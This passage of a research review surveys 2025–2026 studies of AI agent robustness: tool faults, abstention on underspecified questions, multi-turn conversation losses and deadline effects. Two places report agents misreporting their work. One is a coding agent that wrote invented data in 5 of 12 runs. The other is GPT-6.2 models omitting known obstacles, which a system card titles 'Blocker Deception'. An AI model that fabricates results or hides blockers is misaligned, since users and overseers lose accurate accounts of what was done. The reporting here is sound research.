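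As in the Princeton study, rewording the request did more harm in Gupta's tests, where Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. Extra self-criticism didn't help agents recover from faults. A simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47, and one that also wrote reflections on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. The tasks were easy and both models are now old, so the high success rates are weak evidence of how agents would do on harder work.

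Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found larger losses in *AgentNoiseBench*, where accuracy fell by an average of 20.8% across 24 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They altered users' messages with ambiguity, contradictions, irrelevant details, changes of topic and questions at the limits of the agent's knowledge. They also made tools fail or return incomplete, false, misleading or redundant output. Of the changes to users' messages, contradictions did the most harm and ambiguity did little. Noise halfway through a task hurt most models more than noise at the start or end.

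Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise, but the size of the difference depends on the benchmark. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the average success rate was 64% without added noise, 42% with tool noise and 56% with user noise. On VitaBench, which covers food delivery, shops and travel, the figures were 41%, 32% and 33%. The noise was harsher than ordinary accidents because the team tuned the prompt that generated it to lower the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable.

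Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tried to reproduce the mix of faults that developers report with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools. They had a language model classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source MCP projects. About 71% of the failures in the resulting mix were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed output and 10% were delays or missing replies. Permanent failures, which recur until somebody fixes them, made up 91% of the mix.

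With faults in these proportions, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Agents still finished over 90% of their runs, but mostly with much poorer answers. The experiment used two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on 25 tasks in three scaffolds. The larger model didn't keep a larger share of its fault-free score, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage. One scaffold seemed to handle faults better than the other two, but its agents also encountered fewer faults than agents in the most exposed scaffold. Developers are more likely to report persistent bugs than passing ones, so this mix of faults is probably harsher than everyday use.

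### Loud and silent faults

One possible explanation for the disagreement is that agents handle loud faults, such as timeouts and error messages, but miss silent ones, such as plausible false data. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* supports this as far as noticing faults goes. It covers 1,920 runs on 24 tasks with six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, with at most one fault per run. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with a loud fault, 58.8% of runs with a silent one, and 26.8% of clean runs, where the tool call had succeeded. Compared with clean runs, loud faults raised the rate about twice as much as silent ones.

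Success followed a different pattern. Two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched a clean run 59.6% of the time, and runs with a silent fault did so 60.4% of the time, so neither rate was clearly different from ordinary variation between runs. Only losing a tool had a clear effect, lowering the rate to 39.9%. However, this measure overstates how well agents handle silent faults, because it covers only the final state of the simulated environment. If an agent reads a false fuel level and repeats it to the user, the error isn't counted because it doesn't change the environment.

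Losing a tool is an obvious fault, but retrying doesn't fix it. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested separately the effects of how obvious a fault is and whether it is permanent. Nine models attempted 400 tasks, each in a clean version and with four kinds of fault. A temporary fault affected only the first call to a tool, and a permanent one affected every call. To recover, an agent had to retry after a temporary fault or find another route after a permanent one. If there was no other route, it had to stop. The table shows average recovery rates for agents that had been warned about tool failures.

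| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

A fault's loudness and permanence together explain the conflicting results better than loudness alone. Most faults in the Princeton study and all of Gupta's timeouts were loud and temporary, so a retry was usually enough. Most of Iannillo and colleagues' faults were also loud, but they were permanent, and scores fell by 60%. *AgentNoiseBench* is further evidence that loudness isn't the whole explanation, because failed calls did more harm there than false or misleading output. Those failures included unavailable tools and services, which a retry may not restore.

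Scoring accounts for some of the remaining difference. When a permanent fault makes the full answer impossible to reach, Zhu and colleagues count a sensible stop as a success, but Iannillo and colleagues had a language model grade how well the agent completed the task. An agent that correctly reported a failed tool could get a low grade, so part of the 60% drop may not reflect bad decisions. Silent faults also vary, and He and colleagues found that agents often use a false value before any contrary evidence has appeared.

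Warning a model about tool failures can improve its performance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 77% of Zhu and colleagues' clean tasks, 49% of those with a loud temporary fault and 6% of those with a silent temporary fault. When its instructions described possible tool failures and ways to recover, it solved 75.5% of the tasks with loud temporary faults and 28% of those with silent ones. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested a vaguer warning, one added line asking two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, and found that it had no effect.

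Larger models and longer reasoning have helped less than one might expect. Across Zhu and colleagues' six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point higher success rate under clean conditions but only a 4.9-point higher recovery rate. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compared three reasoning models, which think at length before acting, with their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models detected faults 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered at about the same rate. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because reasoning models often treat noise as a meaningful signal and build an explanation around it.

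### The same error, delivered differently

An agent can notice an error and still choose the wrong response. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on errors with a known right response. The model should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the call if the error names a wrong value, and stop and tell the user if access is forbidden. The study kept the error text the same and changed how that text reached the model.

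When the error arrived as the tool's reply, as it normally does, five of the first six models retried the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. The same five models almost always chose the right action after the researchers deleted the failed call from the conversation and restated the error in a note added to the user's message.

But deleting the failed call made Llama 3.3 70B much less likely to stop when it should. It correctly stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors in the normal form but after only 2% when the failed call was deleted, despite the note that retrying wouldn't help. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message, the model stopped every time. Most other models gained little from this change, and one did slightly worse.

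This last form also helped on full tasks. On the loud faults from *When Tools Fail*, it raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion, but it had no measurable effect on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. The software had to identify each error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 30% of the loud faults in *When Tools Fail*. A program given the exact type of each fault did another 17 to 19 points better. Much of the benefit therefore probably depends on telling the agent what type of failure it faces, and the tool's own software often has this information.

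In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the notes, it reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it reported the problem in 7 runs and wrote a results file with invented data in 5. Advice to retry can also be dangerous, because repeating a payment whose confirmation timed out may charge the customer twice. Woo and colleagues would restrict such advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

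### Training with noise

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. They added noise to at most half of the attempts at each task, and increased the noise only when the success rate on noisy attempts came within 5 points of the rate on clean attempts. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B on retail customer-service tasks.

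| Further training | Clean success | Noisy success | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 31.1% | 37% |
| Clean attempts only | 58.6% | 37.7% | 36% |
| Clean and noisy attempts | 60.3% | 43.2% | 28% |

Ordinary training raised success rates both with and without noise, but noise still reduced success by almost the same proportion. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy attempts made that reduction smaller without hurting clean performance. The clean attempts were necessary. On noisy food-delivery tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 21.5% of the time after mixed training, 16% after clean training, and 13.25% when every training attempt contained noise.

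The benefit transferred to new tasks, since the models were trained on artificially generated tasks and improved on established benchmarks. It's less clear whether it would transfer to new kinds of noise. Chen and colleagues measured robustness with *AgentNoiseBench*, which several of them had helped to build, and most of its noise falls into the categories they had used in training. Training on truncated replies and failed calls may not help a model when, for example, a tool's description is wrong.

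## Do models notice missing information, and do they ask for it?

An underspecified task is a request that lacks a detail needed to complete it correctly. For example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices herself. How many slices are left? The question has no definite answer because the number of slices in the whole pizza is missing. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of a problem that a model should decline to answer.

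A model can notice that the total number of slices is missing, decline to give a number, and ask for the total. These are separate abilities, and a model can have the first without the other two. It may write in its reasoning that the total is unknown, then assume 12 slices because 12 divides evenly by three and four, and reply "3". If the pizza had 24 slices, the right answer would be 8. A model can also decline without asking for the total, which avoids a wrong answer but doesn't help the user get the right one.

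### From noticing to declining

Gu and colleagues measured how often models notice missing information and how often they then abstain. They used mathematics questions with a necessary fact removed, along with mathematics, history, science and medical questions from AbstentionBench, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions. They used a language model to classify whether the reasoning in each response identified the missing information and whether the final answer abstained. Its classifications matched human annotators' about 96% of the time.

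In their first comparison, open and closed models solved most complete questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the underspecified ones. The results for two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, show where the failures occurred.

| Response to underspecified questions | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the gap | 54.7% | 47.1% |
| Noticed it and answered anyway | 26.7% | 31.8% |
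| Noticed it and abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |

Gu and colleagues call the mismatch in the middle row the detection-to-abstention gap. Both models answered anyway in about 60% of the cases where they had detected the problem. But most of the unsupported answers came from the first row, where the models hadn't detected it.

Familiar-looking problems may be especially easy to misread. One geometry question asked for the probability that three points lie within a certain distance of each other, without explaining how to choose the points. The DeepSeek and Qwen models would usually assume the standard contest version of such a question. The model that Gu and colleagues examined did this, and its word-by-word probabilities showed little uncertainty.

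The team then tried three remedies. The simplest was to prompt the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information. The second was reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and correct abstentions and penalized abstaining on complete questions. The third, Judge-Then-Solve, also used reinforcement learning, but required the model to list the known facts and state whether they were sufficient before solving the problem. If they weren't, it had to stop reasoning and abstain. The table shows the results for the DeepSeek model.

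| Version | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Complete questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 92% |
| Prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 80% |

Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated the cases where the model noticed a gap and answered anyway, partly because the method's required format makes the model stop once it has written that the facts are insufficient. The training didn't always help models notice more gaps. The Qwen model noticed 72.9% of them after training and 72.8% with the prompt alone.

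The drop in accuracy on complete questions is larger when declined questions are counted. Gu and colleagues report that the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 86.8% after the training, but these figures cover only the questions it answered. The trained model declined 7.6% of complete questions, so it answered only about 80% of them correctly, as the last column of the table shows.

Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how often real questions are incomplete. Compared with the prompt, Judge-Then-Solve leads models to abstain on about 36 more of every 100 incomplete questions, but to answer between 8 and 9 fewer of every 100 complete ones correctly. If an unsupported answer is as bad as a lost right answer, the training is worthwhile once more than about 19% of questions are incomplete. The threshold would be lower in medicine, where an unsupported answer can do much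 more harm than a refusal. The team ran each kind of training only once per model, so another run might give a somewhat different trade-off.

Some useful replies are also hard to classify as either answering or abstaining. For example, a model could reply that if the pizza has $n$ slices, then $\frac{5n}{12}-2$ are left. This formula is correct and shows which fact is missing, but the instructions for scoring the training runs counted a formula with variables as a failure to abstain.

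### Finding the gap and reasoning on

Reasoning models often identify the missing fact early and then keep reasoning for a long time. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from six families on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks. The models were told that information might be missing and that, if it was, they should abstain and stop reasoning as soon as possible.

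Even with this warning, every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering complete questions. The models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, yet they reasoned for at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining reasoning was redundant, such as repeated attempts at a solution.

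The habit seems to come from the training that teaches models to reason at length. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested versions of the models without that training, and these were better at abstaining than at answering, though four of the six model families drove that result. Gu and colleagues mention a likely reason, which is that reasoning training usually assumes every problem has a solution. Rewarding a model only for reaching answers does little to teach it when to stop.

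Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the models with people, who spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The 83 people in the analysis were also better than any of the reasoning models at recognising when to abstain. But the comparison favours the people, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to abstain in their own words.

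The team then trained four small models with a reward that penalised any reasoning after the model had determined whether information was missing. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer complete questions. Both training studies found that models can learn to abstain more often while reasoning less.

### Lost in conversation

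Both studies count a request for clarification as abstention, so they can't show whether a model would get the missing fact and use it properly. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the missing facts arrive later. It split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several messages.

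In one of their problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take Jay to be ready for the snowball fight. In later messages, the user reveals that Jay is fighting his sister, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and, finally, that some melt. A model that answers before the last message will probably give 3 hours, and must abandon that answer when the user mentions the melting.

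The experiment worked as follows:

1. A language model proposed how to split each instruction, and the researchers checked and edited the result. They prepared 600 instructions across six kinds of task.
2. GPT-4o-mini played the user. It could see all the pieces and revealed at most one per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. If the tested model asked a question, the simulated user could reply with the relevant piece.
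3. The tested model could answer, ask or discuss. It didn't know that the first message was incomplete or that more messages would follow.
4. Whenever the model attempted a full answer, the software scored it. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or when the user had no pieces left.

To control for changes in wording, Laban and colleagues also gave models the original instruction in one message, and all the pieces together as a list. Models' scores with the list were 95.1% of their scores with the original, so the rewording explains little of the drop in scores in the split version.

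The study covered 15 models, with ten runs of each instruction per model and condition, or more than 200,000 simulated conversations in total. Models scored an average of 39% lower on the split instructions than on the original ones, and every model lost between about a third and a half of its score. The figures for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, show how the loss varied by task.

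| Task | Original | List | Split | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 25% |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 51% |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 34% |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 48% |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 23% |
| Document summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50% |

These losses are striking because the split condition has an advantage. Laban and colleagues explain in the version of the study published in 2026 that a model can attempt an answer after each message and receives credit for the best one, while it gets only one attempt with the complete instruction.

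#### Ability or reliability?

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. Aptitude is a model's 90th percentile score across ten runs, and unreliability is the difference between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same split instruction differed by about 50 points.

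Some of this contrast comes from how the measures work. On four of the six tasks, each run scores either 0 or 100. If a model goes from succeeding in all ten runs to succeeding in five of ten, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The result therefore means that models could usually still complete the task in some runs, but their chance of success may have fallen substantially.

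Lowering the temperature didn't solve the problem. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points with the complete instruction but still about 30 with the split one. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

#### Early answers as a cause

The researchers found that models attempted full answers too early, guessed missing details, and then relied on those attempts when new facts arrived. Longer replies contained more guesses. Models also paid more attention to the first and last messages than to those in between.

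In a further experiment, the user repeated every piece of information in a single message at the end of a split conversation. The model then had the same information as with the list, but the user's earlier messages and its own replies were still in view. GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the list, 59.1 in the split conversation and 76.6 after the repetition. Putting the facts together thus recovered a little over half of the difference, and the remaining 14 points came from having the earlier conversation in view. The experiment can't separate the effect of the model's replies from that of the user's piecemeal messages.

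Repeating all known facts in every message helped less, raising GPT-4o's score only to 65.3. This remedy is more realistic, though, because it doesn't require predicting which message will be the last. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model for a summary of everything they have told it and start a new conversation with that summary, which leaves out the old answers.

Long conversations don't always make models perform worse. When the team gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document to translate two sentences at a time, the models did about as well as when they received the whole document. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the answer.

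#### Is one fact per message realistic?

People often give several facts at once, so revealing one fact per message could exaggerate the problem. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can seem "unrealistic and adversarial". To test its effect, they split each of 31 instructions several ways, into between two and eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with only two pieces, and splitting the instruction further made little difference.

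This answers the objection that the loss depends on very small pieces. It doesn't show how often users in real conversations leave out a decisive fact until after the model has replied, and it covers only two models. The test may also penalize a reasonable question, because if the model asks for another detail after the last piece, the conversation ends before it can use what it has learned. But the simulated user eventually supplies every necessary fact and never gives up or misunderstands, so real conversations could go worse.

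#### Newer models

The 15 models are now old. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team tested newer models on the same six kinds of task in February 2026. The accuracy loss was 33%, compared with 39% in the original study. Python programming improved the most, with some models losing only 10–20%.

The progress may be smaller than those two figures suggest. The Decoder describes the new loss as the difference between the split conversation and the list, but the earlier 39% compares the split conversation with the original instruction. The older models' loss was about 36% when measured against the list. The rerun predates GPT-6, so it provides little evidence of how much the strongest current models lose.

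Laban expects larger losses when users change their minds during a conversation. This would be a harder test than the original, where later messages add facts but the goal stays the same. If a user first wants the cheapest flight and then decides to arrive before noon, part of the earlier answer becomes wrong, and the model has to work out which parts still apply.

### When should a model ask?

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, the company's coding agent, the model can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, the model makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions.

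This policy is close to the value-of-information rule, but it is OpenAI's own account of how the model behaves, and following it requires recognising which facts matter. GPT-6.1 Sol asked many questions in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, yet most of its first plans were unworkable, so the number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of whether it has learned what it needs to know.

The pizza problem is easy in this respect because only one fact is missing and every answer depends on it. In a longer task, an agent may have to choose which of many unknown facts to ask about, and it may discover the important one only after it has started work.

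### Obstacles that agents don't report

An agent that finds information missing during a task can also finish what it can without reporting the gap. Suppose a user asks for annual sales from 12 monthly files, and one file is missing. If the agent adds up the other 11 and presents the result as the annual total, the user gets a wrong figure and has no reason to check it. Mentioning the missing file would let the user find it or treat the total as incomplete.

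OpenAI found more omissions of this sort in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem on a separate page titled "Blocker Deception".

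*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's overview, which refers to the omission of "known obstacles". The models had therefore encountered the problem and failed to report it, much as Gu and colleagues' models recognised a missing fact and answered anyway, so better detection alone wouldn't fix this.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced the omissions. Gu and colleagues' prompt made the DeepSeek model abstain more often without any training. In both cases, part of the failure came from default behavior that instructions can change. Developers who use GPT-6.2 outside Codex may need to add similar instructions.

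## How do deadlines change decisions?

Checking a record, asking a question and reasoning at length all take time, which most benchmarks don't count. In those benchmarks, the simulated world stands still until the model answers, so an answer that takes a minute gets the same score as one that takes a second. In real use, the facts may change during that minute, or a deadline may pass. The simplest effect of a deadline is that a good answer can arrive too late to use, but deadlines can also put pressure on an agent to break rules.

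A correct decision made too late can have the same result as a wrong decision made on time. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, simulated a conveyor belt on which each part reaches a diverter 400 milliseconds after a camera detects it, and passes unless a controller has rejected it by then. If the part is defective, a controller that rejects it after 500 milliseconds and one that accepts it after 50 both let it through. Both errors count as missed defects, so that count alone doesn't show whether a controller needs to be faster or needs better judgment.

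### A token limit is not a clock

Some tests limit the number of tokens a model may produce, which restricts how much the model writes but not how long it takes. A model that produces 50 tokens a second needs 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer, while one that produces 200 a second needs five. A token limit also doesn't count time spent in a server's queue or waiting for a tool.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three clocks on 50 web and game tasks, such as bidding in a live auction. The paused clock stops while the model generates its answer. The wall clock runs in real time, including server delays. The token clock advances one simulated second for every 64 tokens, regardless of server speed, so a 640-token answer takes effect ten simulated seconds late.

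With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks on the paused clock, 30% on the token clock and 14% on the wall clock. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70%, 34% and 24% on the same clocks. Two models built for live conversation ranked third and joint fourth out of six on the wall clock, but fifth and sixth on the token clock, so fast servers probably explain part of their success. The token clock is fairer for comparing how efficiently models reason, but only the wall clock measures the performance a user would get.

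### Separating lateness from bad judgment

Shin and colleagues measure the two problems separately with a latency-matched control. Three players attempt the same task:

1. A teacher, which is a program with good judgment, decides at once.
2. The same teacher waits as long as the tested model takes before each decision.
3. The tested model plays.

Suppose they score 90, 75 and 70. The 15-point drop comes from the delay, because the teacher's judgment didn't change, and the 5-point drop comes from worse judgment, because the delay didn't change. A faster model with the same judgment could gain up to 15 points, and a better-trained model with the same speed could gain about 5.

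In the study, the teacher was a script that read enemies' exact positions in a first-person shooting game, and the tested model was a small neural network trained to imitate it from short written descriptions. The teacher hit with 95.5% of its shots when it acted at once and 86.8% when it waited, while the model hit with 80.0%. Delay therefore lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, and the model's weaker judgment lowered it by another 6.8.

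The loss from delay is surprising because the model usually decided in about 2 milliseconds, while the game advanced only every 28.6. When the researchers rounded the model's delays to whole game steps, it seemed to lose almost nothing, hitting with 98.6% of its shots. In the running game, it hit with 83.8% on the same set of games, because occasional long delays on the computer had caused it to miss some steps. On a second computer, which skipped fewer than 0.1% of steps, the loss from delay disappeared, so the first computer, rather than the model, had caused most of the lateness. The loss from judgment on the second computer was still 5.6 points.

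The comparison works only if the waiting teacher's delays match the model's. In two of the first five pairs of runs, the delays differed by more than the researchers allowed. The team later gave every player the same schedule of delays in 100 new games, and the model's judgment accounted for a loss of 5.8 points. Retraining the model on situations its own decisions had led to, labelled with the teacher's choices, reduced this loss to 2.8 points.

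The effects of bad judgment and delay don't always simply add together. On the conveyor belt, when the researchers added no delay, the model let through 11.2% of defective parts, and its cost per part was 0.84 higher than the teacher's. Once every answer arrived after the 400-millisecond deadline, the model and the teacher both let every part through and had the same cost, 7.52 per part. The difference disappeared only because their decisions no longer had any effect, so better judgment would have helped only after the system became faster.

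The method also requires a teacher that can perform the task well, which is hard to find for open-ended work.

### Decisions that stay in force

In other applications, the software keeps applying the last answer until a new one arrives. For example, a call centre should stop recording while a customer reads out a card number. If the instruction to pause comes three seconds late, the recording contains part of the number, even though the instruction was right.

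Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, measure the share of time during which the applied decision is correct, which they call in-force accuracy. If $d(t)$ is the decision applied at time $t$, $y^*(t)$ is the right one, and the test lasts $T$ seconds, then

$$A=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \mathbf{1}[d(t)=y^*(t)]\,dt$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two decisions match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a two-minute call has 20 successive right decisions, and a model always judges correctly but takes two seconds to answer. Each answer arrives two seconds late, so the right decision is not in force for 40 of the 120 seconds, and the model's in-force accuracy is 67%.

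When a model's answer is wrong at a given moment, the cause can be lateness, poor judgment, or both. The error comes from lateness if the answer was right for the information the model received but that information is now out of date. If the information is still current, the error comes from judgment.

The benchmark has eight scripted scenarios covering software debugging, an assembly station, support calls and voice-controlled presentations. New information arrives in evenly spaced steps. Lin and Wang recorded the models' answers with two seconds between steps, then recalculated the results for intervals from half a second to eight seconds. The overall score gives each doubling of the interval equal weight.

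| Model | Typical response time | Accuracy ignoring time | In-force accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 2.35 s | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low reasoning | 2.13 s | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | about 1.4 s | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning | 2.44 s | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | about 1.3 s | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Jev | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 58.5% |

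Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed options instead of writing text, scored highest of the six models, even though it lost 35.1% of the time to bad judgment. It lost only another 3.7% to outdated answers. Astra almost never misjudged but spent 47.4% of the time applying outdated answers. Turning off reasoning helped Terra, which still judged fairly well without it, but hurt Luna, which did not.

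Jev's lead comes from the fastest-changing scenarios. If the average starts at one-second intervals instead of half-second ones, Astra and both versions of Terra overtake Jev. With eight seconds between steps, Astra's in-force accuracy was 87.5% and Jev's was 61.6%. The score also weights every second equally, although a second of recorded card digits may do far more harm than a second of outdated advice to a programmer.

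A fast model can give a first answer for a slower one to correct. The best such pair, Perplexity Decider corrected by Astra, scored 69.5%. But late corrections can lower the score if they replace newer answers. With one second between steps, Jev alone scored 56.7%. Adding Terra's corrections lowered this to 49.4% when they could overwrite newer answers, and didn't change it when they couldn't. Lin and Wang calculated these results from separate recordings of the models, so running both together might add further delays.

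### When the late answers are the valuable ones

In an automated laboratory, an answer that misses its deadline may have no effect, because the software carries out a preset fallback such as rejecting the sample. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested whether reasoning is still worthwhile under this rule. Claude models used noisy measurements to decide whether to accept simulated samples. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting earned about 0.

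With no deadline, letting Claude Haiku 5.5 think before answering cut its average regret from 0.268 to 0.057. Much of this gain came from the model working out that there was no time left for another measurement. In a second experiment, where the only options were to accept or reject, thinking raised the average result by 0.123 points with a 60-second deadline but by only 0.005 with a 2.1-second one. With the shorter deadline, 98.8% of answers given without thinking arrived in time, compared with 54.5% of those given after thinking.

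A tester might try to predict this effect by multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by their average value. To check this, the team recorded answers to 1,200 new decisions and applied the 2.1-second deadline afterwards. About 45% of the thinking answers were on time, and the thinking answers as a whole were worth 0.161 more than rejection on average. The predicted gain is therefore 0.073 per decision, but the real gain was only 0.023. The on-time answers were worth 0.051 and the late ones 0.251, because the model had answered quickly mainly when it had hardly reasoned at all. If $t$ is the share of valid answers that arrive on time, and every answer is valid, as here, the prediction is too high by

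$$t(1-t)(\bar v_{\text{late}}-\bar v_{\text{on time}})$$

This comes to about 0.05, which accounts for the difference. Reporting accuracy and average speed separately would not reveal it. The size and direction of the error also depend on the fallback. When the researchers rescored the answers as if the software accepted every sample whose answer came late, the usual prediction understated the advantage of thinking at deadlines of four and six seconds.

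Several comparisons found no clear effect. Medium and high reasoning effort didn't detectably improve Haiku's decisions over low effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an average regret of 0.062 in its fast mode and 0.047 with thinking, a difference that could have been due to chance. The benefit of thinking for Sonnet grew by 0.015 between the 2.1-second and 60-second deadlines, but the interval, from −0.013 to 0.045, includes zero. These results can't rule out small effects, and Sonnet may have already decided too well in its fast mode for thinking to help much.

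It is also unclear which of Haiku's modes was better at 2.1 seconds. Fast answers were ahead by 0.025 in the main replay, but thinking was ahead by 0.025 in a repeat with 300 new decisions, and the interval for that repeat included zero. The overestimate of thinking's value appeared in both runs.

A model that usually meets a deadline can miss it almost every time when its server is also handling many other users' requests. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to a small open model from 8 to 56, the share of its thinking answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The server's total output tripled, so someone measuring only output would have seen an improvement.

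A deadline has little effect when most answers take less time than it allows. On the finance tasks in *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a one-minute limit sharply lowered scores for research into companies' performance, where the slowest tenth of answers took about three minutes or more. A five-minute limit had no meaningful effect on short business briefs, because at least nine in ten took under two minutes.

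### Games that keep running

*Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model in a two-player war game. Players could think for as long as they liked in the turn-based form, but in the real-time form the battle continued while they thought. The ratings reward wins, surviving units and quick victories, and can be compared only within the same form of the game.

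| Version of Qwen3-30B | Turn-based rating | Games won | Real-time rating | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1005.6 | 50% | 972.4 | 42% |
| Non-reasoning | 877.3 | 23% | 1156.7 | 73% |

The non-reasoning version clearly did worse than the reasoning version with unlimited time and better when time was limited. In a related comparison, it took 492 actions per game, while the reasoning version took 95. Speed also depends on the servers. GLM-4.6 had the highest real-time rating, which Li and colleagues attribute to fast servers that let it reason well without long delays.

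A newer comparison shows the same reversal with a larger gap in speed. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev in five of the six when the games paused for each answer. When the games kept running, Sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Sol took about 19 seconds per response and Jev about half a second, so Mario could run into an enemy long before Sol's command to jump arrived.

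Slow reasoning can still help if it happens beforehand. Pan and colleagues had Sol study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average score on new tasks rose to 24.19, without any help from Sol during play. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) instead runs quick and extended reasoning side by side during the game. The combination did better than either alone as time pressure and difficulty rose.

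Even the strongest recent models struggle with tasks that run in real time. GPT-6 Astra did best of the 12 models in *Realtime-Bench*, but it completed only 44% of tasks on the wall clock, and 36% of tasks in all three attempts. Its success rate in the games was 31.7%, compared with 72.0% for people. On the web tasks, which had long instructions and unfamiliar rules, its success rate was 52.2%, compared with 7.3% for people.

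### Gaia2

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated smartphone where messages arrive and appointments change while the agent works. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The time a model spends generating text counts as elapsed time in the simulation.

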